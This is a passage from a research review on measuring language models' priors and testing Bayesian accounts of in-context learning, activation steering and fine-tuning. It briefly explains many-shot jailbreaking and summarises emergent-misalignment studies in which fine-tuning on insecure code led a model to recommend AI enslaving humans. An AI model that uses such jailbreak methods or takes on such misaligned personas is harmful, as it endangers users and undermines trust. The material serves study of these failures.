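In the causal task, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene when not exposed to a certain protein, and how many of another 16 did when exposed to it. It then estimated the strengths of the background causes and the protein, and the researchers used these estimates to simulate new fragments for the next step. The protein could switch the gene on in some chains and could only switch it off in others. The distributions of estimates stopped changing after seven or eight steps and looked much like those from people. GPT-4's priors also resembled people's when the researchers replaced the genes with pencils, medicines, dogs or psychics.

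For everyday quantities, such as film running times and cake baking times, GPT-4's distributions peaked in the same places as people's. The shapes sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate the length of these reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more appropriate.

The researchers judged these resemblances by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs. Similar peaks are fairly easy to see, but comparing graphs by eye is a weak test of whether two whole distributions agree.

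The coin-flip comparison is less convincing. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100. Its answers drifted towards the extremes and formed a U-shaped distribution, in which most coins landed almost always heads or almost always tails. Zhu and Griffiths say that this matches human priors, but they compare it with human chains about names for objects. Reali and Griffiths also ran human chains with coins, each starting from ten flips of which nine landed the same way. In nine of the ten chains, people's predictions moved back towards an even split. So people's prior for coins peaked in the middle, where GPT-4's distribution was lowest.

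Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether the recovered causal priors could predict new judgements. They gave GPT-4 samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments and compared its estimates with those of Bayesian models with three different priors. One of these, the "sparse and strong" prior from earlier research on people, favours a few powerful causes. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between each Bayesian model's estimates and GPT-4's.

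| Prior | Correlation, protein switches gene on | Error | Correlation, protein switches gene off | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

When the protein could switch the gene on, the recovered prior predicted the judgements barely better than a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein could only switch the gene off, the recovered prior improved the correlation more, but its error was slightly larger than the uniform prior's. Zhu and Griffiths interpret these results as evidence that they recovered GPT-4's prior, but the margins are too small to give much confidence in this. The check also uses the average of the posterior to predict each judgement, whereas iterated learning assumes that GPT-4's answers are samples from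 the posterior.

### A chain with no prior in it

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a different explanation for the U-shape. Suppose a system repeats the proportion it has just seen, so after three heads in ten flips it predicts 30 heads in 100. The researcher then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time. If these happen to give four heads, the next prediction is 40. Over repeated rounds, the predictions move up and down by chance.

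Every chain eventually ends at all heads or all tails, because these are the only two states where it can stop. If a batch contains no heads, the system predicts 0 in 100, and every later batch will contain no heads either. Likewise, after a batch of ten heads, every later batch will contain ten heads.

The starting point determines how often each happens. The system repeats the proportion it sees, so the expected number of heads never changes from one batch to the next. If the chain starts at three heads, the expected number is still three at the end, when the only possible values are 0 and 10. Calling the probability of all heads *p*:

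$$10p + 0(1-p) = 3, \qquad p = 0.3$$

So 30 per cent of the chains end at all heads and 70 per cent at all tails. This system has no prior about coins, but the result looks like a belief that coins are completely biased. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior".

Reali and Griffiths had already noticed that learners who report a single best estimate behave like genes under random drift, where one variant eventually takes over by chance. They were studying how languages evolve, but the same mathematics applies here.

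To address this, Cui and Yu propose varying the starting point. Chains that sample from a posterior should reach the same distribution from any reasonable start, whereas the proportion-repeating system ends at all heads in 30 per cent of chains that start with three heads and 70 per cent of those that start with seven. Cui and Yu tried this on six models at temperature 1.

| Model | Result of the coin-flip chains |
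|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ending depends on the start, close to the proportion-repeating prediction |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always all heads |
| Gemma-2-2B | One extreme, but avoids all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Same distribution from every start, centred on half heads |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Same distribution from every start, mostly few heads |

Iterated learning clearly failed to recover a prior from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's chains ended in the same place from different starting points, but Cui and Yu do not interpret this as a belief that coins always land heads. They found that GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. Gemma-2-2B instead avoided predicting all heads. Both models may just repeat the proportion of heads they are shown, except when all the flips agree.

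All six models passed the life expectancy test. A system choosing the lifespan that made the data most probable would always predict that the man was about to die, but none of the models did.

Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so they have not shown that its U-shape was a false prior. But Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains from probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which average one half, and a system that just repeats the proportion of heads it is shown would produce a symmetrical U from them. Separate results for each starting value would help show whether GPT-4 was doing this. With 33 chains from each value, such a system should eventually reach all heads in about 10 of the chains that started at 0.3 and 23 of those that started at 0.7.

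### What the starting-point test misses

Failing the test is good evidence that a chain is not sampling from a prior, but passing it is much weaker evidence that it is. Cui and Yu acknowledge that a deterministic system might pass, though they say this usually signals a specific prior.

In another chain, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 the year in which AI would reach human level and asked when it might surpass people in all areas. They then drew a new year for human-level AI uniformly at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer, and asked again. The chain settled on a median of 2042.

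If a system always added ten years to the year in its prompt, its answers would settle on a median of about 2043 from any starting point. That date would come from the researchers' chosen lower limit of 2024, and moving the limit to 2030 would move the median to about 2049. Nothing here shows that GPT-4 used such a rule, but the starting-point test couldn't detect it. Asking the same question with several different years would reveal it.

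This worry is practical as well as theoretical, because language models are known to have trouble with randomness. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models across several families fail to turn their internal probability estimates into matching random outputs, although powerful ones can convert random seeds from the prompt into a target distribution. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models asked to generate heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm produced heights with a standard deviation of only about 1 to 6 cm. Drawing from a stated distribution differs from answering an uncertain question, but if models' answers to uncertain questions also vary too little, the chains will give the wrong prior.

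A researcher can guard against these problems with the following procedure:

1. Choose a likelihood and describe it in the prompt. If the flips come from one coin with a fixed bias, the prompt should make that clear.
2. Run many chains from widely separated starting points, including some near the extremes.
3. Compare the final distributions from different starts, and check that they have stopped changing.
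4. Ask one of the questions many times, each time in a fresh prompt. The answers should vary as much as the recovered prior implies. With a uniform prior and three heads in ten flips, sampled estimates of the coin's bias should average 33 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A model that says 30 per cent every time isn't sampling.
5. Use the recovered prior to predict fresh judgements, and compare it with a uniform prior and with a simple rule that has no prior, such as repeating the observed proportion.

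### Newer models in the Trust Game

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) applies much of this procedure to 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast. In the Trust Game, player A sends some money to player B, the experimenter triples it, and player B decides how much to return. The researchers gave the language model five past exchanges, and it predicted the fraction that player B would return in a new one. They used that fraction to simulate the next five exchanges.

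Each model ran 270 chains of 30 steps, 30 from each of nine starting fractions between 0.1 and 0.9. Convergence was tested with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the chains have become indistinguishable. All the models met the usual standard, typically within 20 steps. This largely answers the proportion-repeating objection for this task. Each batch contained 75 dollars that player B could return or keep, so the predictions of a system that only repeated proportions would drift slowly by chance, and its chains that began at 0.1 and 0.9 would still be far apart after 30 steps.

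GPT-4.1 came closest to the human results, in which player B returns 37 per cent on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast gave lower figures. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had two peaks, which would not have been visible from averages alone.

Yan and colleagues then put GPT-4.1 in player B's place, showed it one past exchange and recorded how much it returned. The prior from the chains predicted these decisions with an error of 0.119, which is clearly better than a uniform prior (0.161) but only slightly better than the human prior (0.127). This test is more demanding than the one on GPT-4, because the prior came from predictions about someone else but was tested on the model's own choices.

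The widths of these priors are less reliable than their averages. The researchers describe the model's answer as its posterior mean, but the proof requires a sample from the posterior. An ideal Bayesian learner might have a prior with the human average of 0.37 and standard deviation of 0.11. If it always reported its posterior mean, the chain would settle on the right average but with a standard deviation of only about 0.08, and it would still pass the convergence test. Repeating the same question many times would show whether the models were reporting a mean.

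### The effect of prompts and post-training

The recovered prior depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Yan and colleagues replaced the neutral player A with various professions and public figures, GPT-4.1's average return ranged from 30 to 45 per cent. In a more controlled version, they described player A as high or low in warmth and in competence. A player low in both got back an average of 18 per cent. High competence alone raised this to 20 per cent, high warmth alone to about 35 per cent, and both together to about 45 per cent.

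These changes may be reasonable, since a person might also treat a kind expert differently from a stranger. But they mean a single figure for "GPT-4.1's prior about trust" would be misleading. It would be more worrying if the prior changed with wording that shouldn't matter, such as calling the players "person 1" and "person 2".

The evidence on post-training, which teaches a model that continues text to follow instructions, is less direct. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that every language model it tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning gave about 70 per cent heads almost regardless of what it was. Instruction-tuned models followed the prompt better, especially for coins that always landed the same way, but still leaned towards heads. Model size made little difference.

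Choi and colleagues found that instruction tuning can also do harm. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to pick whole numbers from 0 to 99 with equal probability. The version without instruction tuning did badly when it produced one number at a time, but much better in a chain where it repeatedly redrew some of a set of 16 numbers based on the rest. Instruction tuning introduced a bias that carried over into the chain's results.

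Neither study used Zhu and Griffiths's method to recover a prior, and calling a single coin flip is a different task from estimating how often a coin lands heads. For a direct test, researchers could run the same chains, with the same prompts and starting points, on an open model before and after post-training. They would also need to ask each version the same question many times, because post-training may narrow the range of a model's answers, which would change the chain's final distribution even if the prior stayed the same.

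## Testing Bayesian descriptions on large language models

Iterated learning recovers a language model's prior only if the model updates on evidence as a Bayesian would. Some small transformers come very close, because the Bayesian predictor with the right prior has the lowest expected loss on their training data.

Even then, a network may fail to learn that predictor. In another of Feder and Urbanke's experiments with symbols that stood for pairs of values, the code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.13 to 0.14 bits per symbol, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040, close to the ideal 0.038.

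Large language models learn from text whose prior nobody knows, and most then go through post-training, which rewards things other than predicting the next word. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether they are Bayesian.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case that they are, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A document usually keeps to one topic and format, so a network can predict its next word better by inferring what kind of document it is. A prompt full of worked examples resembles such a document. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *c* the hidden concept behind the examples, the claim is:

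$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

Training sets the prior *p*(*c*) and the likelihoods, and the prompt changes only the posterior. Xie and colleagues supported this by training small networks on artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit symbols according to the current state.

If the claim is correct, answers should improve as examples accumulate, and improve faster when the examples are more informative. The order of independent examples should not matter.

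### The martingale test

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A Bayesian learner's predictions about independent data form a martingale when the learner extends the data with its own samples.

Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen three heads in ten flips. It gives heads a probability of (3 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 1/3. It then generates the next flip with that probability and treats the result as data. A head raises its prediction to 5/13, and a tail lowers it to 4/13. The average is:

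$$\tfrac13\times\tfrac{5}{13}+\tfrac23\times\tfrac{4}{13}=\tfrac13$$

An invented flip does not change the system's prediction on average. If it did, the system would be learning from evidence it had made up.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a drug trial to illustrate why this matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate results for the other 50, so it can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions drift, its prediction for a patient depends on how many other patients' results it has already generated.

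The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model received a set of data and continued it many times. They then checked whether the average drifted and whether later changes could be predicted from earlier samples. A model failed if its score fell outside the 95 per cent range for a Bayesian reference model on the same task.

| Data in the prompt | Generated continuation | Result |
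|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | 25 flips | Most models pass, but GPT-4 fails on two of three coins |
| 50 coin flips | 100 flips | Failures are more frequent |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 numbers | All models tested fail except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients, described in words | 40 patients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fail |

With other settings, GPT-3.5 also departed from the reference on the bell curve.

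A third check measured uncertainty, which should shrink at a known rate as the prompt grows. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are weak evidence against an *approximately* Bayesian model because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. The researchers therefore relied mainly on short continuations. The failures on the bell curve and the patients are harder to explain by accumulated error.

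A Bayesian that doesn't assume the data are independent can also fail the test. If it suspects that somebody occasionally swaps the coin, then after three heads in ten flips it should consider heads unlikely on the next flip but closer to an even chance on the hundredth, so its predictions drift for a good reason. Order usually matters in ordinary text, so a language model might well treat a list of flips the same way. Failing the test therefore rules out only Bayesian descriptions in which the model treats the data as independent draws from a fixed source. Failing is still a problem for the drug company, because the order of its patients is irrelevant.

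The failures also limit the method that Aswadi and colleagues used to recover a prior from a network's own continuations, because that method relies on the same property. The method worked well on a small transformer trained on coins of every bias, but that doesn't guarantee it would work on GPT-4. After a prompt with 5 ones in 32 flips, the small transformer's continuations closely reproduced the correct posterior.

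### Coin flips and short memories

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* reaches the more favourable conclusion that language models mostly update correctly from a bad prior. The researchers put sequences of coin flips in the prompt and measured the probability the model gave to heads next. Showing the models some flips did more to correct their bias towards heads than telling them the coin's true bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, as few as three flips brought that probability noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 did not close the gap completely.

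They also fitted a cognitive model to sequences in which the coin changed halfway, from 75 per cent heads to 25 per cent. The model keeps a running count of heads and another of tails. Before each new flip is added, it multiplies both counts by a discount, γ:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad P(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

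Each bracket equals 1 if the flip landed that way and 0 otherwise. When γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for all eight language models, so older flips counted for less. After a long sequence, the latest flip contributes a fraction 1 − γ of the prediction.

| Language model | γ before instruction tuning | γ after | Share of latest flip, before | Share of latest flip, after |
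|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 51% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 12% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 31% | 9% |

For a Bayesian with a uniform prior and a coin whose bias never changes, the hundredth flip gets about 1 per cent of the weight in the estimate. The models' discounts on old flips are too large to call "slight", as the paper does, and are hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the errors come from priors rather than updating. However, the coin in this experiment did change, and a learner that suspected a change would be right to forget old flips. Fitting the same model to a coin that never changes would show whether the forgetting depends on the change or happens regardless. The paper says that instruction tuning generally lowers γ, but γ rose for Mistral-7B, so only two of the three model pairs support this claim.

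Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins with fixed biases. Each coin landed heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, and the models saw 100 flips one at a time in a running conversation. The smaller models often kept their predictions too close to one half. The larger models distinguished the coins more clearly but often overestimated the bias, predicting that a coin would land heads, or tails, nearly every time. The smaller models' predictions could also change visibly when the same flips arrived in a single prompt, though this change in presentation shouldn't matter to a Bayesian.

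A modest prior bias towards heads can't explain predictions like these after 100 flips. A Bayesian learner could make them if its prior allowed only heavily biased coins, much as the memorising predictor treated every new urn as one of its training urns. But, as with rational analysis, we could describe almost any learner as Bayesian if we chose the prior after seeing its answers.

Another of their tasks tests inference and prediction separately. A model saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then had to identify the type (*p*(*c* | *x*) in the formula above) and predict the user's rating of another film (*p*(*y* | *x*)). Larger models identified the type more accurately, but did not reliably use this to improve their predictions. The models were bound to predict somewhat worse than the Bayesian reference, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating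 for each film, while the reference had the full distributions. But Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap between inference and prediction in a medical task, where models had to judge how urgent a patient's condition was.

### Bayesian scaling laws

If in-context learning is Bayesian, it should be possible to calculate how quickly a model picks up a task. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for this. With two candidate tasks, the probability a model gives to the correct next answer after *n* examples is:

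$$p_n=\frac{\rho\,P_+^{\,Kn+1}+(1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho\,P_+^{\,Kn}+(1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

Here ρ is the prior probability of the task that the examples demonstrate. *P*₊ is the probability of each example under that task, and *P*₋ is its probability under the alternative. *K* measures how much the model learns from each example.

Suppose *P*₊ is 0.9, *P*₋ is 0.1 and *K* is 1. The table shows *p*ₙ for two priors.

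| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 1 in 100 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prior of 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Making the task a hundred times less probable delays the model by only about two examples, because each example multiplies the odds by nine. This may explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a prompt with examples of harmful answers until a model that normally refuses starts to produce them.

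Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others that do not involve priors. They tested the laws first on small transformers trained on artificial text like that of Xie and colleagues, then on seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks for the Llama and Gemma models included reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The errors below are percentages of the average probability being predicted.

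| Law | Small transformers, all data fitted | Small transformers, first 5% of data fitted | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |

The Bayesian law best extrapolated the small transformers' curves from their first few points. The transformers also learned faster from longer examples, as the theory predicts, and the fitted priors were roughly uniform, like the mixture that generated their training text. These results are good evidence for the Bayesian description of these networks.

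For the language models, the Bayesian law was no better than the logistic law, and most of the differences between laws were not statistically significant. Any law with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau will fit curves like those in the first table. Arora and colleagues accept this and do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

### How both sets of results can be true

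These findings could be reconciled if language models start from a wrong prior but update correctly. Suppose a model's prior is worth ten imaginary flips, seven of them heads. After 25 heads in 100 real flips, it gives heads a probability of (7 + 25) ÷ 110, or 0.29, so most of its initial error is gone. This accounts for the early errors on coins, but not for the failures that Falck and colleagues found, because a Bayesian with any prior about a fixed coin passes the martingale test.

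A learner with a discount of 0.5, which halves its old counts before adding each new flip, passes the martingale test even though its predictions depend on the order of the flips. For example, if its counts are 1 for heads and 2 for tails, it predicts heads with a probability of 1/3. If it generates a head, the counts become 1.5 and 1, and the prediction rises to 0.6. If it generates a tail, the counts become 0.5 and 2, and the prediction falls to 0.2. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, so the average prediction is still 1/3, as the test requires.

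A learner that discounts earlier evidence would fail the check on uncertainty because the amount of evidence it retains soon stops growing. Discounting could explain why uncertainty shrank slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but nobody fitted a discount to those two models to test this.

The results also depend on the task. Most of the successes come from coin flips and multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single word or letter. Falck and colleagues found the fewest failures in short continuations of coin-flip sequences, and the models they tested did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Writing a number takes several symbols, which may make it harder to keep the probabilities consistent.

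Finally, the scaling laws describe averages over many prompts with examples in random order. Averaging hides order effects, the kind of departure from Bayes' rule that the coin-flip studies detected. A language model could therefore follow a Bayesian curve on average even if few of its individual answers did.

### One belief behind prompts and steering

Activation steering, like putting examples in the prompt, can change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's internal activity. To find a vector for a persona, they average the activity over answers that match the persona and over answers that don't, then subtract the second average from the first. They multiply the vector by a number, *m*, and a larger *m* has a stronger effect.

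Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that both methods change a single quantity, the model's belief in a concept such as "I am answering as a psychopath". Examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior. If *p* is the probability of an answer that matches the persona and *N* is the number of examples, then:

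$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant *b* is the log-odds before any examples or steering, and *a* is the effect of one unit of steering. The last term has the same form as the loss term in the formula for memorising and generalising, which some of the same researchers developed, except that *N* now counts examples in a prompt. As before, α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. (This γ is a scale factor, unrelated to the discount on coin flips.)

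Setting the log-odds to zero again gives the crossover, which here is the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If *b* is −4, *a* is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5 (invented values), an unsteered model needs 16 examples. Steering it towards the persona by 1 reduces this to 4, and steering it away by 1 raises it to 36.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic and convinced that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions answered in character, followed by a new question. They fitted the four parameters at some steering strengths and predicted the answers at others. Their predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B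 and for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and observed takeover points had a correlation of 0.97.

The formula also did well on a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news (0.96). It did less well on traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science (0.87).

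Predicting results at the held-out strengths was fairly easy, because the researchers tested steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1, so most held-out strengths had fitted neighbours on both sides. Predicting the effect of strong steering from weak steering would have been harder, and the formula fails when the vector is too large. Answers then fell back to chance, even with many examples in the prompt. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

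The formula describes behaviour well within its range, but the division into prior and evidence is partly a matter of terminology. The log-odds are a sum, so one unit of steering has the same effect on the answer whether we call it a change of prior or a few extra examples. Bigelow and colleagues call it a prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The examples in the persona prompts were also all in character. Mixing in some out-of-character answers would test the Bayesian account more severely, because the formula for evidence would have to predict how far each one lowers the log-odds.

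### Fine-tuning on a narrow lesson that also fits a broad one

Fine-tuning can be ambiguous in the same way as the dax and the fep. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, for example by recommending that AI enslave humans.

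The training data fit a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be a harmful assistant". If they fit both equally well, the ratio of the two lessons' probabilities stays at its prior value, so the broad lesson can end up the more probable of the two even if it was very improbable beforehand. Suppose its prior was 1 in 10,000 and the narrow lesson's was 1 in 100,000. Fine-tuning rules out the ordinary helpful assistant, which wouldn't write such code, and leaves the broad lesson ten times as probable as the narrow one. In a control experiment consistent with this account, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the general misbehaviour did not appear. A helpful assistant would also answer such a request, so the data were no longer evidence for a harmful one.

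*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the result as a question of inductive bias. The researchers fine-tuned models on harmful advice in a single field, such as medicine. To make a model learn to give harmful advice only in that field, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The broad solution, in which the model became misaligned more generally, reached a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood random disturbances better. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that the distinction it relies on was already useful for the model's predictions.

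In *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) identified patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to characters in the training text. They found that a "toxic persona" pattern had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. This would explain why the broad lesson is easy to learn, since pretraining has already supplied the character and fine-tuning only has to make it more likely.

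These three studies measured how often language models misbehaved, how efficient each solution was and which internal patterns mattered. None of them fitted a cognitive model, which would have meant estimating a prior for each lesson and using it to predict new results. The calculation above is therefore an interpretation, and its numbers are invented.

Arora and colleagues came closer, because they fitted their law before and after fine-tuning. They trained small transformers on five kinds of artificial text, then fine-tuned them on one kind. Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the priors, while larger amounts also damaged the transformers' knowledge of the other four kinds. Larger transformers needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. In Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it back.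 However, none of this training data was ambiguous between a narrow and a broad lesson.

If fine-tuning on insecure code only changes the prior for a harmful persona, it should change *b* in the belief formula but not γ or α. To test this, researchers could fit the formula to an open model before fine-tuning, re-estimate *b* afterwards from the model's answers with no examples in the prompt, and predict how many examples it would then take for the model to adopt the persona. They could also mix good medical advice into the insecure code, which would contradict the broad lesson but not the narrow one. The share of good advice needed to prevent the general misbehaviour would measure how strongly the model's inductive bias favours the broad lesson.

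## Checking whether a description is correct

A cognitive model can fit a network's answers even when it describes the network's inductive biases incorrectly. An exemplar model can fit answers that were produced by a rule, and iterated learning can produce a prior that the network doesn't have. Parameter recovery and varied starting points reveal some of these errors. However, parameter recovery uses answers simulated from the cognitive model, so it can't show whether the method works on a network that the model describes badly.

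### Networks with a known bias

The most direct check is to apply the method to a network that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known bias. Suppose they train a network on thousands of small naming tasks, with colour deciding the name in 80 per cent of them and shape in the rest. Given the dax and the fep as examples, this network should assign "dax" a probability of about 0.8 for the green circle. If the method measures a prior of 0.5 for colour, something is wrong with the method or the training.

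McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, describe a general way to build such networks, which they call inductive bias distillation. It has three steps:

1. Write the desired bias as a Bayesian prior over tasks. McCoy and Griffiths used a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages with short definitions had a higher prior probability.
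2. Sample many tasks from this prior. They sampled 25,000 languages.
3. Train the network to learn such tasks quickly, which is known as meta-learning. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on some strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would learn that language better.

They tested the distilled network, an LSTM, on 56 languages that they had left out of the meta-learning. Their score measured how well the strings to which a network assigned the highest probability matched the most probable strings in the language. The distilled network's scores came close to those of a Bayesian learner that worked directly with symbolic rules. A standard network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples to reach a given score.

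McCoy and Griffiths then trained both kinds of network on up to 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Share of the English text | Units per layer | Perplexity, standard network | Perplexity, distilled network |
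|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

When the networks were trained on all the text, the distilled bias made little difference, because the data determined most of the predictions. More specific tests showed its effect more clearly. The prior included rules for repeating units, so the researchers expected the distilled networks to be better at handling phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". They were better in most of the twelve tests of this kind. On one broad grammar test, the distilled networks' entire advantage came from such items, and without them the two kinds of network scored 73.3 and 73.2 per cent.

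Distillation doesn't copy the prior exactly. It worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs, so the architecture still affects the bias. If a method's measurement differs from the intended prior, the error may come from the distillation and not the method. A researcher can reduce this problem by distilling two opposite biases into networks with the same architecture. Even if neither copy is perfect, a sound method should at least make it possible to identify which network has which bias.

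McCoy and Griffiths built their networks to study language learning, not to validate a measurement method. Other researchers have done simpler versions of the check. Dasgupta and colleagues tried their exemplar-versus-rule score on classifiers whose strategy they knew. Aswadi and colleagues came closer to using a distilled network when they tested predictive Monte Carlo on a transformer trained on coins of every bias, for which they could calculate the correct posterior.

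### Differences between training runs

A method that works can still mislead if the researcher applies it to one unusual network. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how much networks can differ. They fine-tuned BERT, a language network pretrained on ordinary text, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

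On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies on shared words will conclude that it does. Accuracy on sentences of this type ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

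This variation barely showed on the ordinary test, where pairs of networks agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of examples. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well and that the networks' bias is too weak to favour any one of them. If so, the wide spread is a property of the family of networks, and reporting only an average of, say, 30 per cent would hide it.

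They recommend considering several training runs but don't say how many. The number depends on the claim, as these standard calculations show.

| Claim | Training runs needed |
|---|---|
| This particular network goes by shared words | 1, with many test items |
| At least nine in ten networks in the family do so | 29, without a single exception |
| One family does so in 80% of runs and another in 20% | About 10 of each |
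| One family does so in 70% of runs and another in 50% | About 93 of each |

The second row is for 95 per cent confidence. The last two rows are for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Five runs, a common number in machine learning papers, can therefore support only claims about very large differences.

It also matters which part of training the researcher repeats. All 100 networks started from the same pretrained BERT, so they represent only one pretraining run. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites work by Sellam and colleagues in which the pretraining seed affected how much networks agreed on individual test items, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) reports that random initialisation alone could change the scores of image-and-text networks, each pretrained ten times, by more than one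 percentage point on several tasks.

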